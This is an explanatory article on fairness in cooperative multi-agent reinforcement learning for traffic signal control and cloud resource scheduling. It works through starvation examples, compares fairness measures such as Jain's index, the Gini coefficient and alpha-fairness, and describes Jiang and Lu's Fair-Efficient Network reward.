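# Fairness in cooperative reinforcement learning for traffic signals and shared cloud resources

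## Why learning controllers can neglect some users

Fair cooperative reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which groups of controllers, called agents, learn by trial and error to share out a scarce resource while keeping any single user from getting too little. Its applications include traffic signals, which divide green time among road users, and cloud computing platforms, which divide machines among customers. In both, engineers usually train the agents on a total or an average, such as the number of cars waiting at an intersection or the share of processors in use. Such a measure can improve even as one user's share falls to nothing. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* that it is easy to construct a learner that does as well as possible on the standard measure of performance and still fails badly on fairness.

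### Dividing green time and dividing machines

At a signalised intersection, many traffic movements (such as straight ahead from the north or left from the east) would collide if they went together. Engineers group compatible movements into phases, and the controller gives green to one phase at a time. Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2026) set out the constraints in *sumoITScontrol*, a collection of signal controllers for simulation: each phase has a minimum and a maximum green time, and every change of phase takes some seconds of yellow and red, during which little traffic gets through. Switching less often therefore wastes less capacity but makes some road users wait longer.

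A cloud platform receives jobs from customers, and each job needs processor time, memory, storage and bandwidth. The platform decides which machine runs each job and which jobs wait. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Job Scheduling and Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), fixed rules work poorly here because job sizes vary widely and demand fluctuates unpredictably.

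Traffic signal control and cloud resource sharing have the same basic structure. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) describe an intersection as a server that a scheduler must allot among competing flows, a description that nearly fits a data centre. But an intersection has only time to allocate, and all of it goes to one phase at a time, whereas a cloud host can serve many customers at once, and a customer with plenty of processors may still be short of memory.

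### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. For a traffic signal, the state might be the current phase and the queue on each approach, the action might be the choice of the next phase, and the reward might be the negative of the number of waiting cars. For a cloud scheduler, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the state covers the needs of the waiting jobs and the free capacity of the machines, an action assigns a job to a machine, and the reward is typically a weighted mix of goals such as high utilisation, low cost and short response time.

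The agent learns to maximise the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends, and it favours rewards that come soon. Setting γ to 1 − 1/T makes the agent look about T steps ahead, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 steps. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The Q-function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy.

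Most of the methods used for signals and clouds belong to one of two families. Q-learning estimates the Q-function and then picks whichever action has the highest estimate. After each step, with learning rate η, it corrects its old estimate towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates. The resulting method, the deep Q-network or DQN, needs some help to stay stable. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the two standard aids, a store of past experience from which training draws samples at random, and an older copy of the network that supplies the targets. The double DQN, which Raeis and Leon-Garcia use, goes a little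 further: one network chooses the best next action and the other estimates its worth.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A neural network, the actor, gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. In actor-critic methods, a second network, the critic, provides the expectation by estimating the value of each state. An action's advantage, A, is the amount by which its result exceeds the critic's estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also limits how far a single update can move the policy. *Vejde* (2025), a framework for deep reinforcement learning, defines the quantity PPO maximises as the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Once an action with a positive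 advantage is 1 + ε times as likely as before, raising its probability further in that update does not increase this quantity.

### Many agents at once

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) uses a grid of nine intersections and gives each its own agent, which chooses among eight signal phases. A single learner could in principle control the whole grid, but it would have to choose among 8⁹ joint actions, about 134 million, at every step. Each agent observes 64 numbers about nearby traffic and 15 about its own signal and those of its four neighbours.

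This makes the scale of the problem more manageable but introduces other difficulties, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as non-stationarity, credit assignment and coordination. Partial observation causes some of the trouble. An agent that observes only its own surroundings cannot detect that a platoon of cars has just left an intersection three blocks away, so it often helps to give each agent a memory of its earlier observations.

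An agent that learns alone also treats the other agents as part of its environment, but that environment changes whenever the others learn. Suppose an agent has found that a long green for eastbound traffic works well. If the agent downstream changes its signal timing, the same green now fills a road that no longer empties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of oscillation and failure to converge, but says that independent learning works in practice for simple cooperative tasks. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms no longer apply when several agents learn separately at the same time.

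Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. If nine agents receive the same reward when the total queue shrinks, an agent that added to the queue is rewarded as much as the eight that reduced it.

The most common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a central critic has access to the whole state and every agent's action, so the other agents' behaviour no longer looks like unexplained change. During execution, each agent acts on local information alone. Amato observes that this approach requires a separate training phase, for instance in a simulator. In fully decentralised methods, each agent learns separately, in the simplest case using any single-agent method. Some of these methods also let neighbouring agents exchange information during both training and execution.

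Agents differ in how they are rewarded as well as in how they get information. A selfish agent maximises its own reward, such as the negative of the queue at its own intersection, and may do so by pushing traffic onto its neighbour. Agents with a shared reward all receive the same number, such as the total over the whole network, and Amato reserves the word "cooperative" for this case. The traffic literature uses the word more loosely. In the nine-intersection grid, each agent's reward covers only the vehicles on its own incoming roads, although all nine agents use one common policy. Communicating agents send each other observations or other messages, and they may be selfish or not. Messages give an agent more information but don't change its reward. A shared reward doesn't protect any particular user either, because small gains to several others can offset one user's loss in the total.

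### A car that keeps waiting

Starvation means that a user goes unserved for a very long time because serving others scores better. *Transit-MP* (2025), a study of signals that give priority to buses, defines the extreme case, in which, from some moment on, vehicles are waiting to make a movement that never again gets green. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) uses a more practical measure, the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. Drivers tend to regard very long waits as unfair, and *FairSCOSCA* (2026), a study of fairness at arterial signals, links this perception to red-light running and accidents.

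A small example shows how a sensible-looking reward can produce starvation. The example is not from Raeis and Leon-Garcia, but it uses the numbers from their simulated intersection. The main road carries 0.2 cars a second in each direction, 0.4 in all, and one car waits on the side road. To let that car go, the signal must show the main road yellow for 3 seconds, give the side road its minimum green of 7 seconds, and then show yellow for 3 more, so the main road stands still for 13 seconds.

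In that time, 5.2 cars arrive on the main road. Adding up the growing queue second by second gives about 36 car-seconds of waiting, not counting the time the queue needs to clear. The lone car, by comparison, adds one car-second of waiting each second.

Suppose the agent's reward is minus the number of waiting cars, discounted with γ = 0.95 per second. Stopping the main road then adds about 23 discounted car-seconds of waiting there. Because discounting gives the distant future almost no weight, leaving the side-road car waiting forever adds only about 16 more than serving it at once, so the agent keeps the main road green.

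A hundred seconds later, the queue on the side road is still one car and the traffic on the main road is unchanged, so the comparison is still 23 against 16. A penalty that is linear in waiting time adds the same amount for a driver's two-hundredth second as for the first, so a car that was not worth serving at the start may still not be worth serving later. Adding a clock to the agent's observations would not help by itself, because the reward would be the same.

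How long the car waits depends on other drivers. The signal switches if a second car pulls up behind the first, which doubles the saving to about 33, or if traffic on the main road drops below roughly 0.28 cars a second.

A higher discount factor would help here. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of a hundred seconds, serving the lone car saves about 96 car-seconds of delay and adds 33 on the main road, so it gets its green. By the same arithmetic, the agent would still ignore the car once the main road carried more than about 1.15 cars a second. With no discounting, an endless wait would count as infinite delay, and the agent could neglect a lone car only near the end of a training run of fixed length.

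Rewards of this kind are the norm. Penalising queues is equivalent to penalising delay, because the delay that builds up in one time step equals the number of stopped vehicles, as *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay* (2022) proves. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of multi-agent signal control and found that queue length on its own was the most frequent reward. Only two of the studies took account of anyone outside a private vehicle, such as pedestrians. Raeis and Leon-Garcia blame queue-based rewards for intolerable waits because, as in the example, these rewards ignore how long each vehicle has already waited. They propose a penalty that grows with that waiting time.

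A cloud scheduler can neglect a large job much as a traffic signal can neglect a lone car. Suppose that a machine has eight processors, that one customer's job needs all eight, and that other customers keep sending jobs that need one. To start the large job, the scheduler must hold back the small ones until all eight processors are free, which leaves some idle in the meantime. If the reward is utilisation, the scheduler scores higher by giving each free processor another small job. The large job can therefore wait for as long as small ones keep coming, even though the platform's average utilisation stays high.

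### The usual comparisons and the usual test bed

The simplest baseline for a learned signal is fixed-time control, which runs through the phases on a set schedule regardless of traffic. *Smart Traffic Signals* (2025) is typical in using it. Fixed timing wastes green time on empty roads, but it cannot starve anyone in the way just described, because the side road gets a green light in every cycle, however many cars are waiting.

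Max-pressure control is a stronger rival. It is a hand-written rule that gives green where the queue upstream most exceeds the queue downstream. Levin (2023), in *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*, reviews its theory and its record. Let xᵢⱼ be the number of vehicles on road i that will turn into road j, and let pⱼₖ be the average share of the traffic on road j that goes on to road k. The movement from i to j then has the weight

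wᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − Σₖ pⱼₖ xⱼₖ

The controller multiplies each movement's weight by its capacity, adds up the results for each phase and gives green to the phase with the largest sum. Although it needs data only from the roads that touch its own intersection, in a simplified model of traffic it provably keeps the average number of vehicles in the network bounded whenever demand is strictly within the range that some signal timing could handle. Levin tabulates 17 comparisons in realistic simulation, mostly against fixed-time or vehicle-actuated signals, with reported improvements in 14.

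The guarantee applies to the network as a whole and does not limit how long an individual driver waits. Levin warns that a movement may have to wait arbitrarily long for its green, and that drivers may think the signal is broken and run the red. Whether a lone car on the side road faces such a wait depends on which vehicles the rule counts. In the formula above, x includes vehicles that are still moving. On main-road approaches 250 metres long with a limit of 50 km/h, as in the simulated intersection, about seven cars are moving towards the signal at any moment, and they outweigh the one waiting on the side road. The version that Riehl and colleagues implement counts only waiting vehicles. Under that rule, a freely flowing main road has no pressure, so the side-road car gets its green as soon as the main road's minimum green time is up. Another variant keeps a fixed order of phases, which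 gives every movement a turn but reduces capacity somewhat. Results labelled "max-pressure" can therefore come from rules that treat a lone driver very differently.

Nearly all these comparisons take place in simulation, most often in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility). In the review by Zhang and colleagues, 25 of the 44 studies used SUMO. CityFlow, designed for reinforcement learning and for speed, came second with 10. *LightSim* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, calls SUMO the most widely used open-source traffic simulator. The German Aerospace Center developed SUMO in 2002, according to *VissimRL* (2026). SUMO moves each vehicle individually, with rules for following the car in front and changing lanes, and can randomize departures. *VissimRL* also describes SUMO-RL, an add-on that lets researchers connect learning agents and define their own states and rewards.

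## How fairness is measured

Fairness measures start with individual users, because a total across users can hide a neglected driver or customer. Each of the n users has a utility, usually a sum or average of rewards, that measures how well that user fares over time. A formula then combines the utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ into a single score.

In *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) separated deciding what to count for each user from measuring how evenly it is spread. They left the first decision to the application. On a computer network, for example, one could compare users by delay, delay per link travelled, throughput, or the fraction of their demand that the network meets. Where users have unequal claims, they divided each user's allocation by that user's claim. If one customer pays twice as much as another, a split of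 two-thirds to one-third then counts as equal.

Fairness formulas can rank the same allocations differently even when everyone agrees on the utilities. Suppose four users share a resource. Allocation A gives each user a utility of 4, and allocation B gives them 12, 8, 6 and 5. Every user is better off under B, but the gains are uneven.

### Measures of equality

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the utilities divided by their mean ū:

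CV = σ / ū, where σ² = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − ū)²

A coefficient of variation of zero means that all users have the same utility. If no utility is negative, the highest possible value for n users is √(n − 1), which occurs when one user has all the utility. Allocation B has a mean of 7.75 and a standard deviation of 2.68, so its coefficient of variation is about 0.35.

That calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by n. Some papers, including *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019), use the sample version, which divides by n − 1 and raises B's coefficient from 0.35 to 0.40. The difference is about 15% with four users and only half a percent with a hundred, so it matters mainly in small experiments.

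Jain and his co-authors found the coefficient of variation hard to interpret because it has no upper limit that holds for every number of users. They also rejected the plain variance, which depends on the unit of measurement: payments of 1, 3 and 5 dollars have a variance of 4, and the same payments in cents have a variance of 40,000. They proposed what people now call Jain's index:

J = (Σ uᵢ)² / (n Σ uᵢ²)

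Jain's fairness index ranges from 1/n, when one of n users receives the whole resource, to 1, when all users receive the same fraction of what they asked for (*A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations*, 2017). Engineers use it for load balancing, congestion control, and dividing network capacity (*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, 2025).

The index is the coefficient of variation in another form. The sum of the utilities is nū, and the average of their squares is ū² + σ². Substituting both gives

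J = n²ū² / (n · n(ū² + σ²)) = ū² / (ū² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + CV²)

For allocation B, J is 31² / (4 × 269), or about 0.89. The conversion holds only for the population coefficient of variation, and using the sample coefficient would give 0.86. Because each number determines the other, reporting both adds no information.

When some users get equal shares and the rest get nothing, Jain's index equals the fraction of users who get anything. If 10 people out of 100 divide 20 dollars equally, the index is 0.10. Most real allocations are less extreme, and the index can be high for them even when shares are quite unequal. Jain and colleagues prove that if the best-off user has K times as much as the worst-off, the index cannot fall below 4K/(K + 1)². With K = 3, the index is at least 0.75, even though some users get three times as much as others.

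The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income, compares every user with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n²ū)

The Gini coefficient is half the average gap between two users drawn at random with replacement, as a fraction of the mean. It is 0 when all users have the same amount and 1 − 1/n when one of the n users has everything. In allocation B, the gaps between the six pairs of users are 4, 6, 7, 2, 3 and 1, which total 23. The double sum counts each pair twice, so G = 46/248, or about 0.19. Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings use an equivalent formula in *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention* (2021). The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation usually move together, but the second squares each deviation from the mean. In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (2021), Chen and Hooker recommend the coefficient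 of variation when large deviations matter disproportionately.

All three measures are poor at detecting starvation in a large group. If one user gets nothing and the rest share equally, Jain's index is 1 − 1/n, as Gorinsky and Vin (2000) show in *Additive Increase Appears Inferior*. With a hundred users that is 0.99, and the Gini coefficient is 0.01. Gorinsky and Vin prefer the min-max ratio (the lowest allocation divided by the highest) when the aim is fair service to individuals. It is 0 if anyone gets nothing, but it ignores everyone between the lowest and the highest. Jain and his co-authors had already objected that allocations of 1, 3 and 5 and of 1, 4 and 5 have the same ratio.

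### Looking at the worst-off user

The minimum utility, min(u₁, …, uₙ), is a more direct check for starvation. It has the same range as the utilities, and it rises from 4 under allocation A to 5 under B. Max-min fairness means making this minimum as large as possible. Chen and Hooker connect it with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequality is justified only to the extent that it helps the worst-off.

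Max-min fairness, which maximises the lowest utility, can greatly reduce total utility. If one person's welfare takes enormous resources to improve, perhaps because of an incurable disease, max-min fairness gives that person almost everything and keeps everyone else at the same low level. If that person can use only a limited amount, resources may be left over, but distributing them would not raise the lowest utility, so max-min fairness does not require it. A refinement called leximax fixes this by maximising the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on, though it can still greatly reduce the total.

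For traffic, the natural counterpart is the maximum waiting time, the longest that any vehicle waited. It is measured in seconds and has no upper limit, and lower is better. Drivers can easily understand it, but it depends on a single vehicle and tends to grow as a simulation runs longer, because more vehicles are counted. The 95th-percentile waiting time, the value that 95% of waits do not exceed, is steadier, but it ignores how long the worst 5% waited. If 40 vehicles out of 1,000, which could easily be all the traffic from a quiet side road, wait ten minutes each and the others hardly wait at all, the 95th percentile is still close to zero.

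Both figures also depend on when the simulator records a wait. If it records the wait only when a car leaves the intersection, a car that never gets a green light does not appear in the results.

### Three properties of a fair welfare function

The equality measures all rank A above B, although every user would choose B. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one wants to know which outcome is fairer or which is better. Chen and Hooker note that philosophers' views range from an irreducible duty to strive for equality to the view that inequality is unfair only when it lowers total utility. Someone who holds the first view could say without contradiction that A is fairer and B is better. But a controller trained on an equality measure alone can't make that distinction, because it learns only from the score.

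In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021) include efficiency in their definition of fairness. Without it, they argue, giving every user nothing would be as good as giving every user 100. They use social welfare functions, which combine all users' utilities into one number to be maximised, and call such a function fair if it has three properties.

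Impartiality means that W doesn't depend on who gets what. Giving 12, 8, 6 and 5 to the same four users in a different order must leave W unchanged. This assumes that the users are alike in every relevant respect, so the utilities must account for any differences in payment or need.

Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, W must rise when a positive amount ε of utility moves from a better-off user j to a worse-off user i, provided uⱼ exceeds uᵢ by more than ε. For example, taking 1 from the best-off user in allocation B and giving it to the worst-off produces 11, 8, 6 and 6. The total is still 31, but a fair welfare function must prefer the new allocation. Chen and Hooker use a weaker version, which requires only that the transfer not lower W. The minimum utility satisfies only this weaker version, because a transfer between two users who are both above the minimum doesn't change it.

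The third property is monotonicity under Pareto improvement. W must rise with every Pareto improvement, which is a change where at least one user gains and nobody loses. Going from A to B is a Pareto improvement. An allocation that allows no further Pareto improvement is Pareto efficient.

Jain's index, the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation have the first two properties but lack the third. For instance, moving one unit from the user with 12 to the user with 5 raises Jain's index from 0.89 to 0.93 and lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.19 to 0.14, as it should. Problems arise when the total can change. Jain et al. prove that, if everyone else's allocation is fixed, the index rises with the remaining user's allocation up to a certain value and then falls. For the best-off user in allocation B, that value is about 6.6, so cutting this user from 12 to 6.6 would raise the index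 from 0.89 to 0.97 even if the other 5.4 units were wasted.

One remedy is to combine an equality measure with total utility. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, describe this as one of two main approaches in the field. The other uses welfare functions with fairness built in. Their objective is a weighted sum, (1 − β) times total utility plus β times a fairness score, with β between 0 and 1.

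Chen and Hooker object that such a weight is hard to interpret when the two parts have different units. The example supports their objection. With β = ½ and Jain's index as the fairness score, B scores much higher than A, because its total is 31 against 16 and the index can never contribute more than ½. Measuring the same utilities in units a thousand times larger reduces the totals to 0.031 and 0.016, and A then scores higher, even though nothing has changed for any user.

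Multiplying the total by 1 − G avoids this problem, as in an earlier study that Chen and Hooker cite. The product is 16 for A and 25.25 for B, and changing the units rescales both by the same factor. With four users, the product equals a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 7/4, 5/4, 3/4 and 1/4 from the worst-off user to the best-off.

### The generalised Gini function and alpha-fairness

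The generalised Gini function, which goes back to Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, allows other weights in such a sum. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, written u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and adds them up with weights that decrease:

GGF(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, allocation A scores 4 × 15/16 = 3.75, and allocation B scores 5/2 + 6/4 + 8/8 + 12/16 = 5.75. The function has no fixed range, but dividing the score by the sum of the weights gives a number between the allocation's minimum and its mean, which is 4 for A and about 6.1 for B. B therefore scores the same as an allocation that gives every user about 6.1. The difference between this number and B's mean of 7.75 is the penalty for inequality.

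Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) explain in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the three properties follow from how the function is built. Sorting makes it impartial, and positive weights ensure that any user's gain raises the score. Decreasing weights ensure that the score also rises when a better-off user transfers utility to a worse-off one. For example, moving 1 from the best-off user in B to the worst-off adds 1/2 and subtracts 1/16, which raises the score from 5.75 to 6.1875. If all weights were equal, the function would be a plain total, and if only the first were above zero, it would be the minimum utility.

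Chen and Hooker see no obvious way to choose the weights. Their effect also depends on the number of users. If each weight is half the one before, the tenth-worst-off user has a weight of less than a thousandth. Weights that look moderate for four users would therefore come close to max-min fairness for the hundreds of vehicles in a traffic simulation.

Alpha-fairness puts the dislike of inequality into a curve instead of a ranking. Mo and Walrand (2000) introduced it in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* for data rates on computer networks. In its usual form, it adds up a transformed utility for each user:

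W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and W(u) = Σ log uᵢ if α = 1

At α = 0, the α-fair objective is the plain total of users' utilities. As α rises, an extra unit counts for less when it goes to a user who already has a lot, and as α grows without limit, the best allocation approaches the max-min one. At α = 1, the objective is proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. This is the same as maximising their product, which economists call Nash welfare. The product is 256 for A and 2,880 for B. Equivalently, an allocation is proportionally fair if moving to any other feasible one changes users' utilities by percentages that add up to zero or less.

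Chen and Hooker interpret α in terms of trade-offs between users. For small changes, each unit gained by user i makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units by a better-off user j. In allocation B, each unit gained by the user with 5 makes up for a loss of 2.4 units by the user with 12 when α = 1, and about 5.8 units when α = 2.

This number can change the allocation considerably, as in a small network of the kind Mo and Walrand discuss. One connection crosses two links, and each link also carries a local connection of its own. Suppose each link has a capacity of 1. The total is highest, at 2, when the long connection gets nothing and each local one gets 1. Proportional fairness gives the long connection 1/3 and each local one 2/3, for a total of 1.67. Max-min fairness gives all three 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Mo and Walrand say it is controversial which allocation is fair, because under max-min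 fairness the long connection uses more of the network than the others do. A similar question arises for a driver whose route crosses two congested signals.

When α is 1 or more, a single user with zero utility drives the score to minus infinity, whereas Jain's index can stay high if only one user among many is starved. A very low but nonzero utility can still be offset by a very high one. Chen and Hooker point out that, for two users, utilities of 4 and 4 are equivalent to 0.1 and 160 under proportional fairness. This is less of a concern at an intersection, because extra green time cannot make a driver 40 times better off if that driver would hardly have waited anyway.

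*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) lists minimum utility, the generalised Gini function and Nash welfare as popular fairness measures in multi-agent learning. B scores higher than A on all three.

| Measure | Possible values | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0 (equality) to √(n − 1) | 0 | 0.35 | A |
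| Jain's index | 1/n to 1 (equality) | 1 | 0.89 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 0 (equality) to 1 − 1/n | 0 | 0.19 | A |
| Minimum utility | As for the utilities | 4 | 5 | B |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 1 | Any number | 5.55 | 7.97 | B |
| Generalised Gini function, weights 1/2 to 1/16 | Any number | 3.75 | 5.75 | B |

The ranges for the three equality measures assume that no utility is negative and that at least one is positive.

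### Waiting times and negative rewards

Traffic studies often have data on waiting times, where lower is better. Researchers can apply Jain's index to these data, but the result can be perverse. For example, the index is 0.89 when four drivers wait 12, 8, 6 and 5 seconds, but rises to 1, its maximum, when all four wait five minutes.

Worse, adding the same delay for everyone improves the score. Jain and his co-authors prove that giving each user the same extra amount raises the index, or leaves it unchanged if the allocation was already equal. This is sensible for benefits, since an extra dollar each makes an existing gap less important. For waits, it means that holding all four drivers for another minute lifts the index from 0.89 to 0.998. The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation have the same defect. Another problem is that all three measures depend only on the ratios between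 waits, so waits of 1 and 3 seconds get the same score as waits of 100 and 300 seconds.

The 1984 report on Jain's index gives an example in which equal delays conceal unequal service. Several users share a network path, and each has a window, which is the number of unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. In the report's simple model, response time depends on the sum of all the windows, so it is the same for every user and its index is always 1, even when larger windows make everyone wait longer. Throughput, however, is proportional to each user's own window. If two users have windows of 1 and 3, the second gets three times the throughput of the first, and the index for throughput is 0.8.

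*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) states the general requirement for inequality indices, which is to express each person's outcome as a benefit that is never negative. The obvious way to convert waits is to subtract each one from a constant, but the choice of constant largely determines the result. Subtracting the four waits from 20 seconds gives a Jain's index of 0.95, and subtracting them from 300 seconds gives 0.9999. Reporting the mean and maximum wait next to the index avoids the worst misreadings, because readers can then see when waits are equal but long, such as five minutes each.

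Flipping the sign of waiting times, as most traffic rewards do, does not change Jain's index, because the index squares both the sum and the individual terms. Waits of 12, 8, 6 and 5 therefore score the same as rewards of −12, −8, −6 and −5. If some utilities are positive and others negative, the sum can be zero, and the index then drops to 0, below its supposed minimum of 1/n.

Alpha-fairness fails on negative rewards because Mo and Walrand defined it for positive data rates. Proportional fairness uses a logarithm and the α = ½ case uses a square root, neither of which has a real value for a negative number. Some whole-number values of α do produce results, but they are misleading.

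The α-fairness formula can favour unequal outcomes when rewards are negative. For example, if two intersections have rewards of −4 and −12, then with α = 2 each reward u contributes −1/u, for a total of 0.33. If the rewards change to −3 and −13, the gap widens but the total rises to 0.41. Mo and Walrand explain that concavity, the flattening of the curve as utility rises, protects users with little. For negative numbers, the curve with α = 2 steepens instead, so gains to the better-off intersection count for more. With α = 3, each reward contributes −1/(2u²), so −12 scores higher than −4, and a controller trained on that formula would learn to lengthen queues.

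The α-fairness formula works again if a constant is added to make every reward positive, but the constant then influences the trade-off as much as α does. Suppose α = 1 and two intersections have rewards of −4 and −12. Adding 13 gives them utilities of 9 and 1, so a small gain for the worse-off intersection counts nine times as much as an equal gain for the other. Adding 100 gives utilities of 96 and 88, so the same gain counts only 1.09 times as much.

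The generalised Gini function works on negative rewards without adjustment, because it only sorts the rewards and takes a weighted sum. It gives −9.06 for rewards of −12, −8, −6 and −5, and −3.75 for four rewards of −4, so it correctly ranks the second set higher. Adding a constant to every reward shifts all scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

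## Rewarding each agent for taking an equal share

A single fairness score for the whole group runs into the credit-assignment problem. In 2019, Jiang and Lu addressed this by giving each agent its own reward, based on how far its utility is from the group's average. They defined fairness as equal use of a common resource, and named routing, traffic lights and cloud computing as systems that need fair sharing. They called their method the Fair-Efficient Network, or FEN, and note alongside their code that "fen" is also the Chinese word for "share".

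In FEN, the agents are also the users whose utilities should be equal. With one agent per traffic signal, that would mean equality between intersections, regardless of how unequally drivers at the same intersection are treated.

### The fair-efficient reward

The utility uᵢ of agent i is its average reward per step so far, and ū is the mean of all the agents' utilities. Jiang and Lu measure unfairness by the coefficient of variation. They argue that self-interested agents will easily use up a limited resource, so that one agent hardly affects ū, and its own contribution to the squared coefficient is then roughly (uᵢ − ū)²/ū². With this in mind they propose the reward

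r̂ᵢ = (ū / c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

The numerator, ū/c, measures efficiency as how fully the group is using the resource, where c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step. The denominator grows with the agent's distance above or below the average, as a fraction of that average. The small number ε, which Jiang and Lu set to 0.1, prevents division by zero.

Suppose four agents share a machine that gives 1 per step to whichever agent holds it, so c = 1. If they keep it busy and take equal turns, each has a utility of 0.25 and a reward of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. An agent that holds the machine 40% of the time is 60% above the average, and its reward drops to 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. An agent that holds it 10% of the time also receives about 0.36. If all four take equal turns but leave the machine idle half the time, each receives 0.125/0.1 = 1.25.

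The choice of ε affects how heavily the reward weighs equality against output. At 0.1, equality counts far more, since an agent that strays 10% from the average loses half its reward, as much as it would lose if the whole group's output halved. A reviewer of Jiang and Lu's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called the formula "fairly arbitrary" because many others would have the same theoretical properties.

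Like alpha-fairness, the formula fails when rewards are negative. If two intersections have utilities of −4 and −12 and c is 1, each agent receives −8/0.6, or about −13. If both have −8, each receives −80, so the agents would learn to make their utilities unequal.

### What the two propositions prove

Jiang and Lu's first proposition is that if all agents follow the best policies for this reward over an infinite horizon, the result is Pareto efficient. If some of the resource went unused, the agents could divide it in proportion to what they already had. Every ratio uᵢ/ū would stay the same while ū rose, so every agent's reward would rise, and the original policies could not have been the best. The best policies therefore use the whole resource, so no agent can gain unless another loses.

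According to the second proposition, the best policies also divide a fully used resource equally. If they did not, the agents taking more than the average could give up the excess. The others would then face a smaller version of the same problem and, by the first proposition, would use up what was left. Repeating this step would eventually give every agent a higher reward, again contradicting the assumption that the policies were the best.

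Both proofs rely on a resource that any agent can transfer to any other, in any proportion, and that is worth the same to each of them. Jiang and Lu limit their setting to common resources, such as processor time, memory and bandwidth, which no agent can stop others from using and which shrink for everyone else when one agent uses them. Time on a shared machine fits this description well. Green time fits it only within a single intersection, where two approaches can trade seconds, because a signal cannot transfer spare green time to another intersection.

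The propositions also describe the best joint outcome but do not show that agents who learn separately will reach it. Suppose each agent in the shared-machine example holds the machine 5% of the time, leaving it idle for the other 80%. Each receives a reward of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. If one agent uses some of the idle time and raises its share to 6%, its reward falls to about 0.22 because its share is now above the average. No agent therefore gains by being the first to use more of the idle time, although all four would gain if they did so together. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers found the propositions uninformative and asked for a proof that the reward minimises the coefficient of variation. The published paper does not contain one.

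### A controller that switches between sub-policies

An agent may need to act differently in the same surroundings depending on how the others are doing, and Jiang and Lu thought this was too hard for a single policy to learn. FEN therefore gives each agent a controller and four sub-policies. Every 25 or 50 steps, depending on the experiment, the controller chooses which sub-policy to use. The controller learns from the fair-efficient reward. The first sub-policy is selfish and learns only from the ordinary reward, such as the reward of 1 for holding the machine. PPO trains both the controller and the sub-policies.

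The other three sub-policies receive neither of these rewards. Jiang and Lu wanted them to behave differently from one another, so that the controller would have a real choice, and to explore widely. Each maximises

J = I(Z; O) + H(A | O)

where Z is the number of the sub-policy in charge, O is what the agent observes and A is its action. The first term, the mutual information, measures how much the observations reveal about which sub-policy is running. The second is the entropy, or randomness, of the actions.

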